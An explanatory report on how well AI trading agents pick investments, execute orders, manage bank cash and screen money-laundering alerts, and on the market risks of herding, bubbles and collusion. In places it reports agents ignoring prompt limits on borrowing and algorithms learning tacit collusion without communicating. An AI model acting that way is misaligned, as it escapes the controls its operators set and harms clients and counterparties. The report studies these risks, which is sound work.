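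Newer models have had similarly mixed results. In HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026), ten models each traded a $100,000 account, mainly in currencies, for six weeks from April 2026. Returns ranged from 9.9% for Qwen3.5 Plus to -15.1% for DeepSeek V3.2 (the school named Qwen the winner in one part of its announcement and Kimi K2.5 in another). GPT-5.4 roughly broke even and Claude Opus 4.6 lost money. Models that did well on the school's reasoning tests didn't reliably trade well.

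The largest record comes from a company that builds trading agents. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes 3,505 agents that traded their users' money for 21 days in February and March 2026. All ran on the same Qwen model and traded memecoins, cryptocurrencies whose value rests mostly on popularity. Only 16% finished with a profit, though fees of 2.3% per trade made this a severe test.

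The company's second group of agents paid much lower fees than the first but still lost money. These agents traded cryptocurrency and other futures from June to August 2026, mostly in simulated accounts at live prices. In the last days of the record, 41% of their completed trades made money, compared with 50% for human amateurs on the same exchange. Only 15% of the agents were ahead over the week, compared with 53% of the amateurs. Barton and colleagues took the human sample from the exchange's leaderboard, so the human figures may be too high. The company had reason to want a better result, which makes its admission that neither group of agents could predict prices more credible.

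### How long it takes to tell skill from luck

These contests are too short to show which models can choose investments well. The standard measure of performance is the Sharpe ratio, which is the return above what safe government debt pays, divided by the volatility of the returns. A fund that beats government debt by 10 percentage points a year, with annual volatility of 10%, has a Sharpe ratio of 1, which is very good over a long period.

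The next step is to ask how easily luck could have produced the result. Suppose a fund has an average yearly excess return of μ and a volatility of σ. After T years, the uncertainty in the average (its standard error) is σ/√T. The t-statistic is the average divided by that uncertainty:

t = μ ÷ (σ/√T) = Sharpe ratio × √T

Researchers usually want a t-statistic of at least 2, which a trader with no skill would reach only about once in 40 attempts. A very good trader, with a Sharpe ratio of 1, needs four years to get there, because √4 is 2. A trader with a ratio of 0.5 needs 16 years. In a 17-day contest, √T is only about 0.2, so the very good trader's t-statistic would also be about 0.2, too low to distinguish skill from luck.

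We can also solve the formula for the performance an agent would have needed in each contest to provide evidence of skill.

| Test | Length | Annual Sharpe ratio needed |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, US stocks | 2 weeks | 10.2 |
| Alpha Arena, crypto | 17 days | 9.3 |
| HKU Business School | 6 weeks | 5.9 |
| LiveTradeBench | 50 trading days | 4.5 |

GPT-4.1 had the best Sharpe ratio of the 21 stock portfolios in LiveTradeBench, at 2.64. This is a high ratio, but over 50 days it gives a t-statistic of only 1.2. If 21 traders had no skill and traded independently, we would expect the luckiest to have a t-statistic of about 1.9. The agents weren't independent, since they all chose from the same 15 stocks, but 1.2 is still unremarkable for the best of 21.

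The formula is only an approximation because it assumes that one day's return does little to predict the next and that extreme days are rare. Neither assumption is quite true, least of all in cryptocurrency. Running thousands of agents at once doesn't solve the problem either, because if they use the same model to trade the same coins in the same three weeks, they are mostly repeating one experiment.

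Short contests are also weak evidence that a model lacks skill, so headlines saying AI can't trade went too far. However, these contests can quickly reveal bad risk control. A client can reasonably object to losing 63% in 17 days without waiting for four years of data, and a model that takes positions large enough to lose that much shouldn't control position size.

### Why backtests mislead

Researchers can get more data from a backtest, which runs a strategy on past prices to see what it would have earned. JPMorgan did this in 2026 with agents built on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to EMARKETER's *JPMorgan's AI agents outperformed traditional investment portfolios in a simulation*, the agents classified the state of the economy, for example as stagflation (high inflation with weak growth), and divided the money between asset types accordingly. All of them had better risk-adjusted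 returns than the bank's own rules-based system. The best also beat a standard portfolio of 60% stocks and 40% bonds, with lower volatility.

JPMorgan itself warned that such results don't show that the agents will keep outperforming in live markets. That caution was right, mainly because a language model may have learned the outcomes in training. Its training data includes years of articles explaining which investments did well in 2022 and why, so it could classify the economy of 2022 correctly by drawing on hindsight.

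Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested how much GPT-5.6 Luna had memorized by asking it, without providing any data, how individual stocks had moved during 20-day periods in 2022. The model got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. Its ranking of the moves had a correlation of 0.69 with the true ranking, where 1 would be perfect. For periods after its training data ended, the correlation fell to 0.25, with a margin of error that included zero.

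Careless handling of dates can also leak future information into a backtest. Suppose a company announces good results at 16:05, five minutes after the market closes. If the researcher files the news under that day, the simulated agent can buy at the 16:00 price, before the news existed. Wang tested a simple rule that bought after good news and bet against the stock after bad news. With news filed by calendar date, the rule earned $32 on each $10,000 trade. When he used the minute of publication and let the rule trade only at the next market opening, it lost $6.70 per trade.

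The choice of stocks also affects the results. Holding equal amounts of the 56 large companies in Wang's test, which takes no skill, would have returned 40% in 2020, compared with 17% for a fund tracking the S&P 500. The test used companies that are large today, which leaves out the ones that shrank.

Many simulations also leave out costs. LiveTradeBench assumes that agents can rebalance for free, and in the simulated accounts in Barton's record, orders never move the price. Nof1 found in its early runs that fees wiped out many small gains, so an agent that looks profitable in a simulation without fees may be trading too much to profit once it pays them.

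The last problem is selection bias. A researcher who tries 20 worthless strategies has about a 37% chance that at least one will reach a t-statistic of 2, and that is the one most likely to appear in a paper or a sales pitch. Agents make this worse because they can invent and test strategies so easily. The usual remedy, which *Agentic Trading* (2026) recommends, is to hold back some data for a single final test. Public contests have a similar weakness. ThinkAdvisor reports that a blogger tracked 11 contests and found at least one profitable model in each, but the median model made money in only two.

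Researchers have tried to avoid the memory problem by testing models only on recent events. StockBench uses the months after the models' training data ended, while AI-Trader and LiveTradeBench follow the market live. Wang points out that nobody can rerun a live test when a new model comes out, and that both approaches leave a short sample. Results from a short sample may be due to luck.

### What a more careful backtest found

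Wang's backtest is the best evidence so far on whether agents can choose investments. He ran six models 91 times through three periods in the US stock market: the crash and recovery of 2020, the falling market of 2022, and the rising market of 2026. The agents saw each headline only after its publication. They traded through each period twice, once with real company names and once with the names and dates disguised.

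Wang then separated skill from luck and market movements. An agent that simply owns stocks will make money when the market rises, and one that favours fast-growing companies will do well when those companies are popular with investors. Investors call the return from following the market "beta", and the return that neither the market nor an investment style like this explains "alpha". A cheap index fund can provide the same return as an agent that has only beta.

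None of the 91 runs had statistically significant alpha. In the median run, the market and a few common investment styles explained 78% of the return. Wang also compared each decision with the same decision applied to a random stock from the same industry on the same day. The agents' decisions ranked at the 54th percentile on average, compared with the 50th expected by chance. A simple rule that followed price trends made more money than any agent.

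The agents seem to have bought companies with good news after the price had already adjusted. They earned just as much when Wang removed their headlines or replaced them with another company's. Lopez-Lira, by contrast, considers language models good at forecasting price moves from headlines. Both could be right if the advantage has disappeared as more traders use the same models, or if only those who trade within minutes benefit. In either case, the headlines would not help an agent that trades once a week, as Wang's did.

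The agents may have had some alpha, although none was statistically significant. Even with a year of daily returns, the 95% margin of error on a Sharpe ratio is nearly 2 in either direction, so a good trader could easily go undetected in any one run. The comparison with random stocks is more sensitive because it uses every decision, but the agents scored barely above the halfway mark on it.

The most serious objection is that public tests cover the wrong agents. Wang's models were small or mid-sized. A hedge fund could use a stronger model, feed it private data and give it better access to the market. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, is quoted in ThinkAdvisor as saying that he has seen no trading bot with a lasting edge, but that successful ones would be kept secret. He's right about the secrecy, so outsiders can't rule out that some fund already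 has an agent worth trusting.

A stronger general-purpose model may not be enough, though. Barton and colleagues gave several leading models the same 416 situations from their records and found no detectable difference in the quality of the models' decisions. In LiveTradeBench, a model's popularity ranking as a chatbot had almost no correlation with its stock returns. Better reasoning helps with problems that have a findable answer, but in a market other traders have usually acted on that answer already, and many of them now have the same model.

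For now, a firm that wants an agent to choose investments has to produce its own evidence that the agent can do this well. Even if other firms have succeeded in secret, that is no reason to trust this firm's agent.

### Executing an order someone else has decided on

Judging how well an agent executes orders takes much less evidence, because every order is a separate measurement. A firm can give an agent and a conventional algorithm similar orders and compare the prices they get. Suppose the price of a single order varies by about 0.2% for reasons neither can control. After 1,000 orders each, an average advantage of 0.02% would give a t-statistic of about 2.2. A busy trading desk could collect that data in weeks.

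None of the tests above makes this comparison. LiveTradeBench doesn't model execution, and Lopez-Lira had to run his simulated market in rounds because the models respond too slowly for continuous trading. The tests do show how well agents follow instructions, which matters most for an agent executing someone else's order.

AI agents follow simple instructions well. Wang added one line telling an agent to keep 30% of the portfolio in cash when markets looked uncertain or risky. The agent then held less in stocks in all six comparisons, by an average of 30 percentage points, and the largest fall in the portfolio's value shrank by 9.4 points. Agents in Lopez-Lira's market stuck to their assigned strategies even when this lost them money. That trait is useful for carrying out orders, though it would be alarming in an investor.

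They do less well when following an instruction requires judgement about risk. Barton's second group of agents could choose how much to borrow. A careful trader borrows less when prices swing wildly, but the agents' typical leverage was five times in both calm and wild markets. When losses used up the money behind a position, the exchange forcibly closed it. The rate of these closures rose from 0.7% in the calmest conditions to 4.3% in the wildest.

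The company tried to fix this by requiring the model to calculate, before each trade, how far the price could fall before a forced closure. The agents did so in only 45% of cases, and even then they borrowed just as much. Barton and colleagues concluded that the order-handling software must enforce the limit. An instruction in the prompt can get an agent to write down the risk without getting it to borrow less.

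Small details of presentation also changed what agents did. Barton's agents saw a list of the three biggest risers and bought the third about 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was much the same but not listed. When Nof1 listed prices from newest to oldest, several models read them in the opposite order despite explicit notes, and so mistook a rising market for a falling one or vice versa. Switching "free collateral" and "available cash" in the prompt also confused them. Conventional software doesn't make this kind of mistake because it reads a price from a labelled field.

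So a firm has little reason to replace a good execution algorithm with a language model. The model could still help, for instance by reading the news, which the algorithm can't do, and pausing a large sale when a takeover is announced. The algorithm would split the order and time the trades, which it does faster and more reliably than the model.

A similar division of labour might suit investing. *The Alpha Illusion* (2026), a critique of trading agents by Ye, Han and colleagues, proposes using language models to extract information from news and company filings, and separate programs to forecast prices, decide how much to buy and place the orders. The language model would influence trades but not decide them, and a firm could test each program separately.

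### Managing a bank's cash

Banks send each other large payments through central bank systems that settle each payment immediately and in full. A bank that holds too little money in the system has to delay payments, but holding more is expensive. Each bank's cash managers decide how much to set aside in the morning and which payments to send first.

Cash management suits an agent better than picking stocks because it doesn't require outguessing other investors. In *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, Aldasoro and Desai (2025) tested OpenAI's o3 model on three invented scenarios, running each ten times.

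In the simplest scenario, the bank has $10 and two $1 payments waiting, and it may have to make an urgent $10 payment in the next period. The model held back the small payments in all ten runs. In the second scenario, the bank is likely but not certain to receive some money, and nine of the model's ten answers were the same.

In the third scenario, the bank must calculate how much money to set aside at a cost of 1.5%. It has a $5 payment to send now and will probably have to send an urgent $10 later, while two incoming payments of $5 are each 99% likely. Eight times out of ten, the model set aside $5, which is a good answer because it costs only 7.5 cents and the incoming payments will almost certainly cover the rest. Setting aside nothing would probably leave the bank $5 short when the urgent payment fell due, and delaying that payment would alone cost 15 cents.

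The model's reasoning was weaker than its answer. Its summary gives the chance of having to borrow as 0.045%, based on the case in which both incoming payments fail. But the bank can't make the urgent payment if either one fails, and the chance of that when the payment is due is about 1.8%, roughly 40 times higher. The mistake didn't matter here because a shortfall cost little, but it could matter a great deal to a real bank that relied on the model's estimate.

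One of Aldasoro and Desai's checks suggests that the model's consistency is not the sign of reliability they take it to be. The model seems to have learned that cash managers are cautious, but not how cautious to be. The check repeated the first scenario with smaller and smaller chances of the urgent payment. At 0.5%, the model still held back the small payments every time, and at 0.1% it did so in seven runs out of ten. In those seven runs, it delayed $2 for certain to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of delaying $10. That makes sense only if delaying a dollar of the urgent payment is about 200 times as bad as delaying a dollar of the others.

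The experiments support using such a model as an assistant, which is mostly how Aldasoro and Desai present it. They also had a later version of ChatGPT fill in a questionnaire about similar situations by itself. It tended to ask for a human when something looked wrong, such as several $50 million transfers from a client who normally sent between $1 million and $5 million. But no real money moved, the scenarios had only a few payments, and they didn't compare the model with a human cash manager or the rule-based software that already handles routine payments.

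A bank could fill that gap fairly quickly. It has records of every payment it sent and received last year, so it can replay those days with the agent in charge and add up the cost of delays and idle money. The bank's private payments are much less likely than stock market history to be in the agent's training data. Each day produces a measurable cost, so one year would give the bank about 250 results, including the few bad days when an overcautious or careless agent would do the most damage.

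## What happens to markets when many AI agents trade at once?

A firm can test its own agent on past orders and payments, but the test leaves out other firms' agents. If many agents react to the same event in the same way, they can together cause a crash even though each does its job well.

Suppose 50 funds each own €100 million of the same bond, and each has told its agent to sell a fifth of the holding if the price drops 3% in a day. This is a sensible precaution for a single fund, but when the price drops 3%, the agents all try to sell at once, for a total of €1 billion. If buyers want only €300 million near the current price, the price has to fall much further, which may trigger other funds' selling rules. A broker's size limit wouldn't help, because it checks each €20 million order separately, and each is reasonable on its own.

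Crowded selling like this can happen without AI. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), from 26 November, says that hedge funds in many government bond markets borrow heavily and follow similar strategies. When some of them cut their borrowing, this seems to have helped push up interest rates on French government debt.

AI agents could make crowding worse, mainly because many firms may use the same few models. Imagine 100 funds whose agents each have a 10% chance of misreading a central bank's statement. If the mistakes are independent, about 10 agents will misread it and the other 90 will trade against them. If all the agents run on one model, there may be a 10% chance that all 100 misread it. The average is 10 mistakes in both cases, but only the second case can crash a market. A fund that tested only its own agent would measure the same 10% error rate in both.

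Using different models reduces this risk but may not remove it, since the models are trained on much the same text and receive the same news. The agents' speed makes the risk worse, because fifty agents might all sell within a minute. Fifty human managers would probably spread their decisions over several hours, giving buyers time to notice the lower price.

### The Federal Reserve's herding experiment

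Traders herd when many of them take the same position by following one another or the same signal. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve working paper, Hansen and Lee (2025) tested whether AI agents follow one another. They repeated a 2009 laboratory study by Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino, replacing its 32 professionals from financial institutions in London with language models.

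Eight traders deal in an asset that is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100. Each trader gets a private hint, white for good or blue for bad, which is right 70% of the time. In every period, all the traders state what they would do if their hint were white and if it were blue. A computer then picks one trader, draws that trader's hint and carries out the matching choice. The others see the trade but not the hint. The computer adjusts the price, which starts at 50, and the game continues until each trader has had one turn.

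In the first version of the game, the price fully reflects earlier trades, so traders never profit from copying them. If those trades have moved the price to 70, a trader with a good hint should value the asset at about 84 and buy, while one with a bad hint should value it at 50 and sell.

In the second version, the computer sets prices as if there were only a 15% chance that anyone has real information, so it moves the price slowly. After two purchases, the price is about 58. A trader who knows that the hints are real should value the asset at about 69 even after receiving a bad hint, and so should buy whichever hint it receives. This kind of herding is profitable for the trader, but the market price never reflects the trader's own information.

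Hansen and Lee used four models, all since superseded. They called a decision rational if the trader would buy on a good hint and sell on a bad one.

| Trader | Rational decisions, copying never pays | Rational decisions, copying sometimes pays |
|---|---|---|
| Human professionals | 46% | 51% |
| Average of the four models | 61% | 97% |
| Llama 3 70B (Meta) | 98% | 100% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 71% | 100% |
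| Nova Pro (Amazon) | 38% | 89% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 37% | 100% |

In the first version, the professionals ignored their hint when buying or selling in 19% of decisions, compared with 9% for the models. When the models did this, they always went against the crowd. Hansen and Lee conclude that wider use of AI could mean fewer bubbles, though they call this speculative.

The averages hide large differences between models. Two of the four scored below the humans in the first version, mostly because they chose not to trade when they received one of the two hints. In the second version, copying would have been more profitable in 37% of the models' decisions, but they never copied, so calling them "rational" is generous.

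The models avoided herding largely because they overlooked what other traders' actions revealed. In one round, the price had fallen to 15.52 after a run of sales, and two agents chose to buy even on a bad hint. One reasoned that a bad hint makes the asset worth 30, which is true only before anyone has traded. At that price, a trader with a bad hint should have valued it at about 7. Mistakes like this steady the market but cost the trader money, so a firm would want to correct them.

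Hansen and Lee then tried to correct this behaviour. They describe the new agents as guided towards maximising profit, but the prompt also told them when copying was the best choice. In the second version of the game, these agents herded in 47% of decisions, although herding would have been profitable in 82%. Their average payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the laboratory's currency. Raising the stakes alone did not have this effect, as the models behaved much the same when each unit was supposedly worth £1 million.

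A real firm cannot tell its agent which trades will be best, because nobody knows, but it can train the agent on what has made money in the past. Following the crowd has often made money, so the changes firms would make before trusting an agent with money may make it less calm than the agents in the main experiment.

The same paper also contains some evidence on what happens when firms share a model. When Hansen and Lee used red for the good hint and green for the bad one, Claude 3.5 got every decision wrong, even though the instructions explained the colours. Claude 3.7 was unaffected. If most firms had been using Claude 3.5, they would have made the same mistake at the same time. Giving the models different characters, such as a robo-adviser or a human driven partly by greed and fear, hardly changed how they traded, so firms that write different instructions for the same model may get less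 variety in trading than they expect.

The experiment can't show how often agents would herd by following the same signal, because each agent received its own hint. Real agents will often read the same company report within seconds of each other, and can end up making the same trades without copying each other.

### Collusion without an agreement

Competing traders can also do harm through tacit collusion, which means keeping prices away from the competitive level without any agreement. Winston Dou and Itay Goldstein of the Wharton School and their colleague Yan Ji used simulated markets to study it in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025). According to Hansen and Lee's summary, self-taught trading algorithms coordinated their trades and earned more than they would have under competition.

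A simplified example shows what there is to gain. Two funds both know that a share priced at €100 is worth €110. The price rises by €1 for every 10,000 shares they buy between them, and they pay the final price for all their shares.

- If each buys 25,000 shares, the price rises to €105 and each fund makes €125,000.
- If each buys about 33,300, the price rises to €106.67 and each makes about €111,000. This is the competitive result, since neither fund can do better by changing only its own order.
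- If one buys 37,500 while the other stays at 25,000, the first makes about €141,000 and the second about €94,000.

Both funds gain from restraint, but each has an incentive to buy more than its share. Human traders would need some understanding between them to hold back, but algorithms can learn to do so through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions, records the profit from each and gradually chooses the most profitable ones more often.

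One way this can happen is through retaliation. Suppose one fund's algorithm buys heavily for two rounds whenever the price jumps unexpectedly. A rival that cheats by placing a large order gains about €16,000 at first but then loses about €28,000 over two rounds of ordinary competition. After enough trials, the rival's program records a low score for cheating and stops placing such orders. Each program has learned only that large orders tend to precede poor profits, and has no information that the other exists.

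Algorithms can also learn to avoid large orders because of bad luck. Prices move for many unrelated reasons, and a large order loses more than a small one when the price moves the wrong way. If a program tries a large order at a bad moment, it gives large orders a low score and rarely tries them again, so the score is never corrected. A score that is too high after a lucky trade is soon corrected, because the program keeps placing large orders. Two programs that learn in this way can both settle on small orders.

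Hansen and Lee describe collusion as deliberate coordination, which hardly fits programs that have merely been unlucky. But whether the two funds coordinated or were unlucky, whoever sells to them loses the same amount, receiving €105 instead of €106.67 for a share worth €110. The price also ends up further from the share's true value, so it is less useful to everyone else. An investigator would find no message between the funds.

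Dou, Goldstein and Ji showed that trading software can collude without communicating, but not that the agents banks are now buying would do so. Their traders were reinforcement-learning programs, not language models. Such a program can spend thousands of rounds learning how the others respond, whereas a language model usually doesn't change while it trades. A language-model agent might collude sooner, because its training data includes a great deal about price wars and retaliation and its memory can record what rivals did last time. That is only a plausible argument. Hansen and Lee left collusion out of their study, and their game gave each trader only one turn per round, too few for anyone to retaliate.

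### Bubbles in markets made up of AI traders

In a bubble, an asset's price rises well above what its future income justifies, usually because buyers expect to resell it for more. *Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) looked for bubbles in simulated markets where every trader was an AI agent. The simulations used 14 language models. Some markets had 20 agents running on the same model, and others had 24 split evenly between two models.

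Each agent started with 100 units of cash and four shares, and traded for 20 periods after some practice. Each period, a share paid a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0, with equal odds, and cash earned 5% interest. At the end, the organisers bought back all the shares at a fixed price. The average dividend was 0.7, so a share was worth 0.7 ÷ 0.05, or 14, throughout the experiment. Every agent had the figures for this calculation, the same one Lopez-Lira's agent did correctly for its $28 share.

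Bubbles formed anyway. The agents expected recent price rises to continue, and they tended to sell shares that had gained while keeping shares that had lost, as many human investors do. They wrote down their plans before each trade, and during bubbles these plans included buying because the price was rising and staying in to ride the bubble. An agent with such a plan may know that the share is worth 14 but expect someone else to pay 20.

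The agents' trades followed their forecasts closely, whereas human investors' forecasts have surprisingly little influence on what they buy, partly because of inertia and trading costs. In a real market, human inertia probably slows a bubble down, and agents that act on every forecast would remove that effect.

Ouyang and Sui also found that prompts discouraging particular biases made the bubbles significantly smaller, while prompts encouraging the same biases made them larger. They suggest that regulators could use prompts as guardrails.

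This seems optimistic as a policy. A fund that expects to profit from a bubble has no reason to tell its agent to stay out of it, and a regulator could find out only by inspecting every firm's private instructions. Prompts are also unreliable safeguards, as Barton and colleagues found when they tried using them to limit borrowing. The experiment does show that the wording of instructions can affect a whole market, so thousands of firms starting from the same vendor's template could itself be a risk.

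### Why some experiments find calmer markets

In another experiment, by Thomas Henning and colleagues (2025), language-model traders kept prices close to an asset's real value. Hansen and Lee cite it alongside their own results as a sign that AI could make bubbles less likely.

The results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments gave agents different opportunities. In Hansen and Lee's game, each trader makes one trade and is then paid the asset's true value, so nobody can buy at an inflated price in the hope of reselling for more. Ouyang and Sui's agents could resell for 20 periods, and bubbles depend on resale. Resale can't be the whole explanation, since Ouyang and Sui based their market partly on Henning's. The choice of models and the wording of the instructions probably explain some of the remaining differences.

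AI traders can also be calmer than people and still produce bubbles. Hansen and Lee compared their agents directly with professionals. Ouyang and Sui mainly compared theirs with patterns from earlier human experiments, and found that the agents made similar mistakes rather than worse ones. These results suggest that language models don't reliably calm or destabilise a market. Their behaviour depends on the model, the instructions and the rules of the market, all of which firms and vendors can change within days.

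None of these experiments includes the mechanisms that do the most damage in a real crash. Ouyang and Sui's agents could not borrow money or bet on a fall by selling shares they didn't own. In real markets, a fund that has borrowed to buy shares may have to sell them when the price drops, however highly its agent values them, and its selling lowers the price further and forces other borrowers to sell too. The simulated traders also acted in turns or had their orders matched once a period, so the experiments can't reproduce machines reacting to each other within seconds, as they did in the flash crash of 2010.

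The simulations also leave out people and conventional algorithms, which for now make up nearly all of the real market. A few AI agents that don't follow the crowd could steady a market of excitable people, but they might behave quite differently when most other traders are copies of themselves.

### What central banks expect

Bank of England officials have become more worried about trading agents since 2024, although their warnings are mostly about what agents could do later. Jonathan Hall is an external member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the UK financial system as a whole. In his speech *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall (2024) considered how firms' use of AI models might create such threats. According to a Global Trading article about the speech, also titled *Monsters in the deep?*, he was concerned about "deep trading agents", semi-autonomous systems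 that might collude undetected or make market swings worse. He added that a firm's head of trading would be responsible if one went wrong.

In October 2025, Hall told a committee of MPs that the Bank of England saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that point (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). He named herding as one possible risk. By November 2026, he was warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Liquidity means that some firms are always willing to buy or sell. If those firms' agents all withdraw at once, even a modest sale can move the price a long way.

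Breeden made a similar argument in a speech at Sintra in June 2026. She said that agents that respond alike to the same trigger could amplify a market fall, especially if their objectives drift from the ones they were given. In her view, regulators now have to ask whether each firm uses its own model properly, and also whether anyone can observe and contain what the models do together.

Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the Bank of England rejected a charge by Parliament's Treasury Committee that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. The Bank said it was running simulations and planned to test agents for herding. It is doing some of this work through Project Logos, a joint project with Germany's Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS).

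The BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market in which language-model agents manage portfolios. The researchers will compare the agents' choices with those of managers that follow fixed rules, and look for conditions that make the agents' decisions more or less alike. This fills two gaps in the published experiments by addressing the problem of many firms relying on the same models, which Hansen and Lee set aside, and by comparing agents with the automated systems they might replace. The project was still under way in November.

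The danger is limited for now because few agents have the authority to cause it. The Financial Policy Committee judged in November 2026 that the use of AI agents in systemically important financial functions remained limited, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The Committee wants safeguards to develop as agents gain authority, and accepts that harm could arise even when each agent works as intended. The Bank of England also notes that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control agents, both singly and in groups.

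Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, raised similar concerns on 16 November, warning about herd-like trading, manipulation by self-learning algorithms and collusion. He also worried that agents acting for ordinary bank customers could move deposits fast enough to accelerate a bank run. CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* reports that 87% of the contacts the Fed surveyed named AI as a salient risk to the financial system. That figure is weak evidence about trading agents, since many of those contacts were thinking of cyberattacks or a fall in AI companies' shares.

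If the committee is right that sound agents can do harm together, a firm can't decide from its own test results alone whether to let its agent trade. The tenth fund to delegate trading to a particular model adds little risk to the market, but the five-hundredth may add a lot, even if its agent is identical and has an equally good record. Only a regulator or an exchange could distinguish the two situations, and it would need to know which firms use which models.

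### What circuit breakers can and cannot stop

A market-wide circuit breaker stops trading in a whole market when prices fall too far. In the US, trading in all shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. In the last 35 minutes of the day, only the 20% limit applies. A firm's kill switch, by contrast, stops only that firm's orders.

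Circuit breakers work best when selling has little to do with what the shares are worth. A pause breaks the loop in which one machine's sale triggers the next, and it gives buyers time to arrive, as they did after the five-second halt in 2010. It also lets people find out what their agents are doing and change the instructions.

Hansen and Lee point out that herding is harder to deal with when the herd is right. If investors are selling a bank's shares because the bank is really short of capital, a 15-minute pause in trading won't fix the shortage. A pause may not stop mistaken selling either, if every agent restarts with the same model, instructions and misread news. Agents that know what index level triggers the pause might even sell faster as the index approaches it, to get out before trading stops.

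Many of the harms would never trigger a circuit breaker. Colluding algorithms hold prices slightly away from their proper level without causing a crash. The US rules halt trading only when prices fall, so a bubble can grow for years. Stopping share trading doesn't stop agents from selling bonds or currencies, which mostly change hands outside exchanges, or from moving customers' deposits to another bank.

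Breeden has raised the possibility of a new safeguard, similar to a circuit breaker or kill switch, that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. To stop only the faulty agents, the exchange would have to know which orders came from them, and an order to sell 500 shares looks the same whoever placed it. Firms could label their orders with the model that produced them, but switching off a popular model would stop the agents using it to buy as well as those using it to sell, just when the market most needed buyers.

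## Should an AI agent be allowed to close a money-laundering alert?

Closing alerts is probably the most tempting anti-money-laundering job to give to an agent. Most alerts have an innocent explanation, and checking them is tedious and takes a lot of staff at a large bank. But a few alerts concern criminals, and a bank that closes one of those seldom learns of the mistake.

### From a payment to a report

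Monitoring software checks customers' transactions against a set of rules. US banks must report cash transactions that total more than $10,000 in a day, so one common rule flags customers who keep just below that amount. A customer who deposits $9,500 on Monday, $9,200 on Tuesday and $9,800 on Thursday would set off an alert. The deposits may be structuring, the offence of splitting up cash to avoid the report, or they may be a restaurant's takings.

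Before closing or escalating the alert, an analyst might check whether the deposits match the restaurant's card sales and whether the restaurant has banked similar amounts for years.

FinCEN (2025), the US Treasury's financial crime unit, and the banking regulators explain in joint guidance that a bank must file a suspicious activity report on a transaction of $5,000 or more if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that, for instance, the customer designed it to evade the cash-reporting rule. Deposits near $10,000 are not enough on their own to require a report. The bank has 30 days to file from first detecting the facts, or up to 60 if it can't identify a suspect. A bank may have only seconds to hold a suspicious payment, but it has weeks to decide whether to close the alert, so speed is not much of a reason to remove the analyst from that decision.

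Good figures on how many alerts prove false are scarce. Undated teaching slides by Digital-AI-Finance give an unofficial figure of 95% to 99% for systems that use rules alone. According to FinTech Global, the software vendor ComplyAdvantage found that more than 70% of firms have false-positive rates above 30%. It also reports rates well above 90% in some cases for screening, which compares customers' names with lists such as sanctions lists. These figures are compatible, but they leave a very wide range of possible rates. Firms also usually count an alert as false because an analyst closed it, so the false positives include any guilty customers the analysts missed.

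### The arithmetic of 10,000 alerts

Suppose a bank has 10,000 alerts, of which 500 deserve a report, and an agent correctly escalates 95% of those 500 and correctly closes 80% of the other 9,500. The agent would wrongly close 25 alerts and wrongly escalate 1,900.

| | Deserve a report | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent escalates | 475 | 1,900 | 2,375 |
| Agent closes | 25 | 7,600 | 7,625 |
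| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The agent closes 7,625 alerts and is right about 99.7% of them, missing 25 cases that should have been reported. An analyst who misses 10% of the reportable cases would miss 50. One in five of the alerts left for investigators deserves a report, compared with one in twenty before the agent screens them.

Overall accuracy is a misleading measure here. The agent is right about 81% of the 10,000 alerts, while a program that closed every alert would be right about 95% of them and catch nobody. A bank needs to know separately what share of the guilty cases the agent misses and what share of the innocent ones it clears.

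Comparing the agent with the analyst also makes the agent look better than it is, because an analyst still has to review the alerts it escalates. If that analyst misses 10% of the 475 reportable cases, the bank misses about 47 more, for a total of more than 70, compared with 50 when analysts reviewed every alert. The total would stay at 50 if the agent's 25 mistakes were all cases the analyst would have missed anyway, but it can't fall below 50 unless the analysts improve. An agent that closes alerts can only remove cases from the queue, so being better than the analysts isn't enough for it to help the bank catch more criminals.

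The analysts might well improve, since they could spend about four times as long on each remaining alert. The bank would miss less crime overall if their miss rate on those alerts fell from 10% to below about 5%. But if the bank cuts analysts in proportion to the queue, those who remain get no extra time per alert, and the bank saves money but probably misses more crime.

Letting the agent close alerts alone also saves less analyst time than it seems to. At the 10 minutes per drafted case assumed earlier, an analyst would need about 1,270 hours, or three-quarters of one full-time job, to review the 7,625 alerts the agent would close. With a million alerts a year, a bank would save the work of about 76 full-time analysts, and the agent would wrongly close 2,500 cases.

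A bank might hope to catch those mistakes by checking a random sample of the closed alerts. If it checks 200, the chance of finding no mistakes at all is roughly

(1 − 25/7,625)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.52

So there is about an even chance that the sample shows no errors. If the agent missed twice as many guilty cases, the chance would still be 27%. Both figures assume that the checker recognises every mistake, which is generous. A review of 200 closed alerts that finds no errors therefore tells a manager very little about whether the agent misses 5% or 10% of guilty cases.

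### What the performance evidence covers

Banks use two kinds of AI on alerts. The older kind is a machine-learning model that learns which combinations of amount, frequency and customer type led to reports in the past, then scores each new alert. Like a credit scorecard, it is easy to test on past cases. The newer kind, a language-model agent, is harder to test, but it can use information that doesn't fit into a score, such as a customer's explanation of a payment. A good record for the scoring model is almost no evidence of how well the agent will perform.

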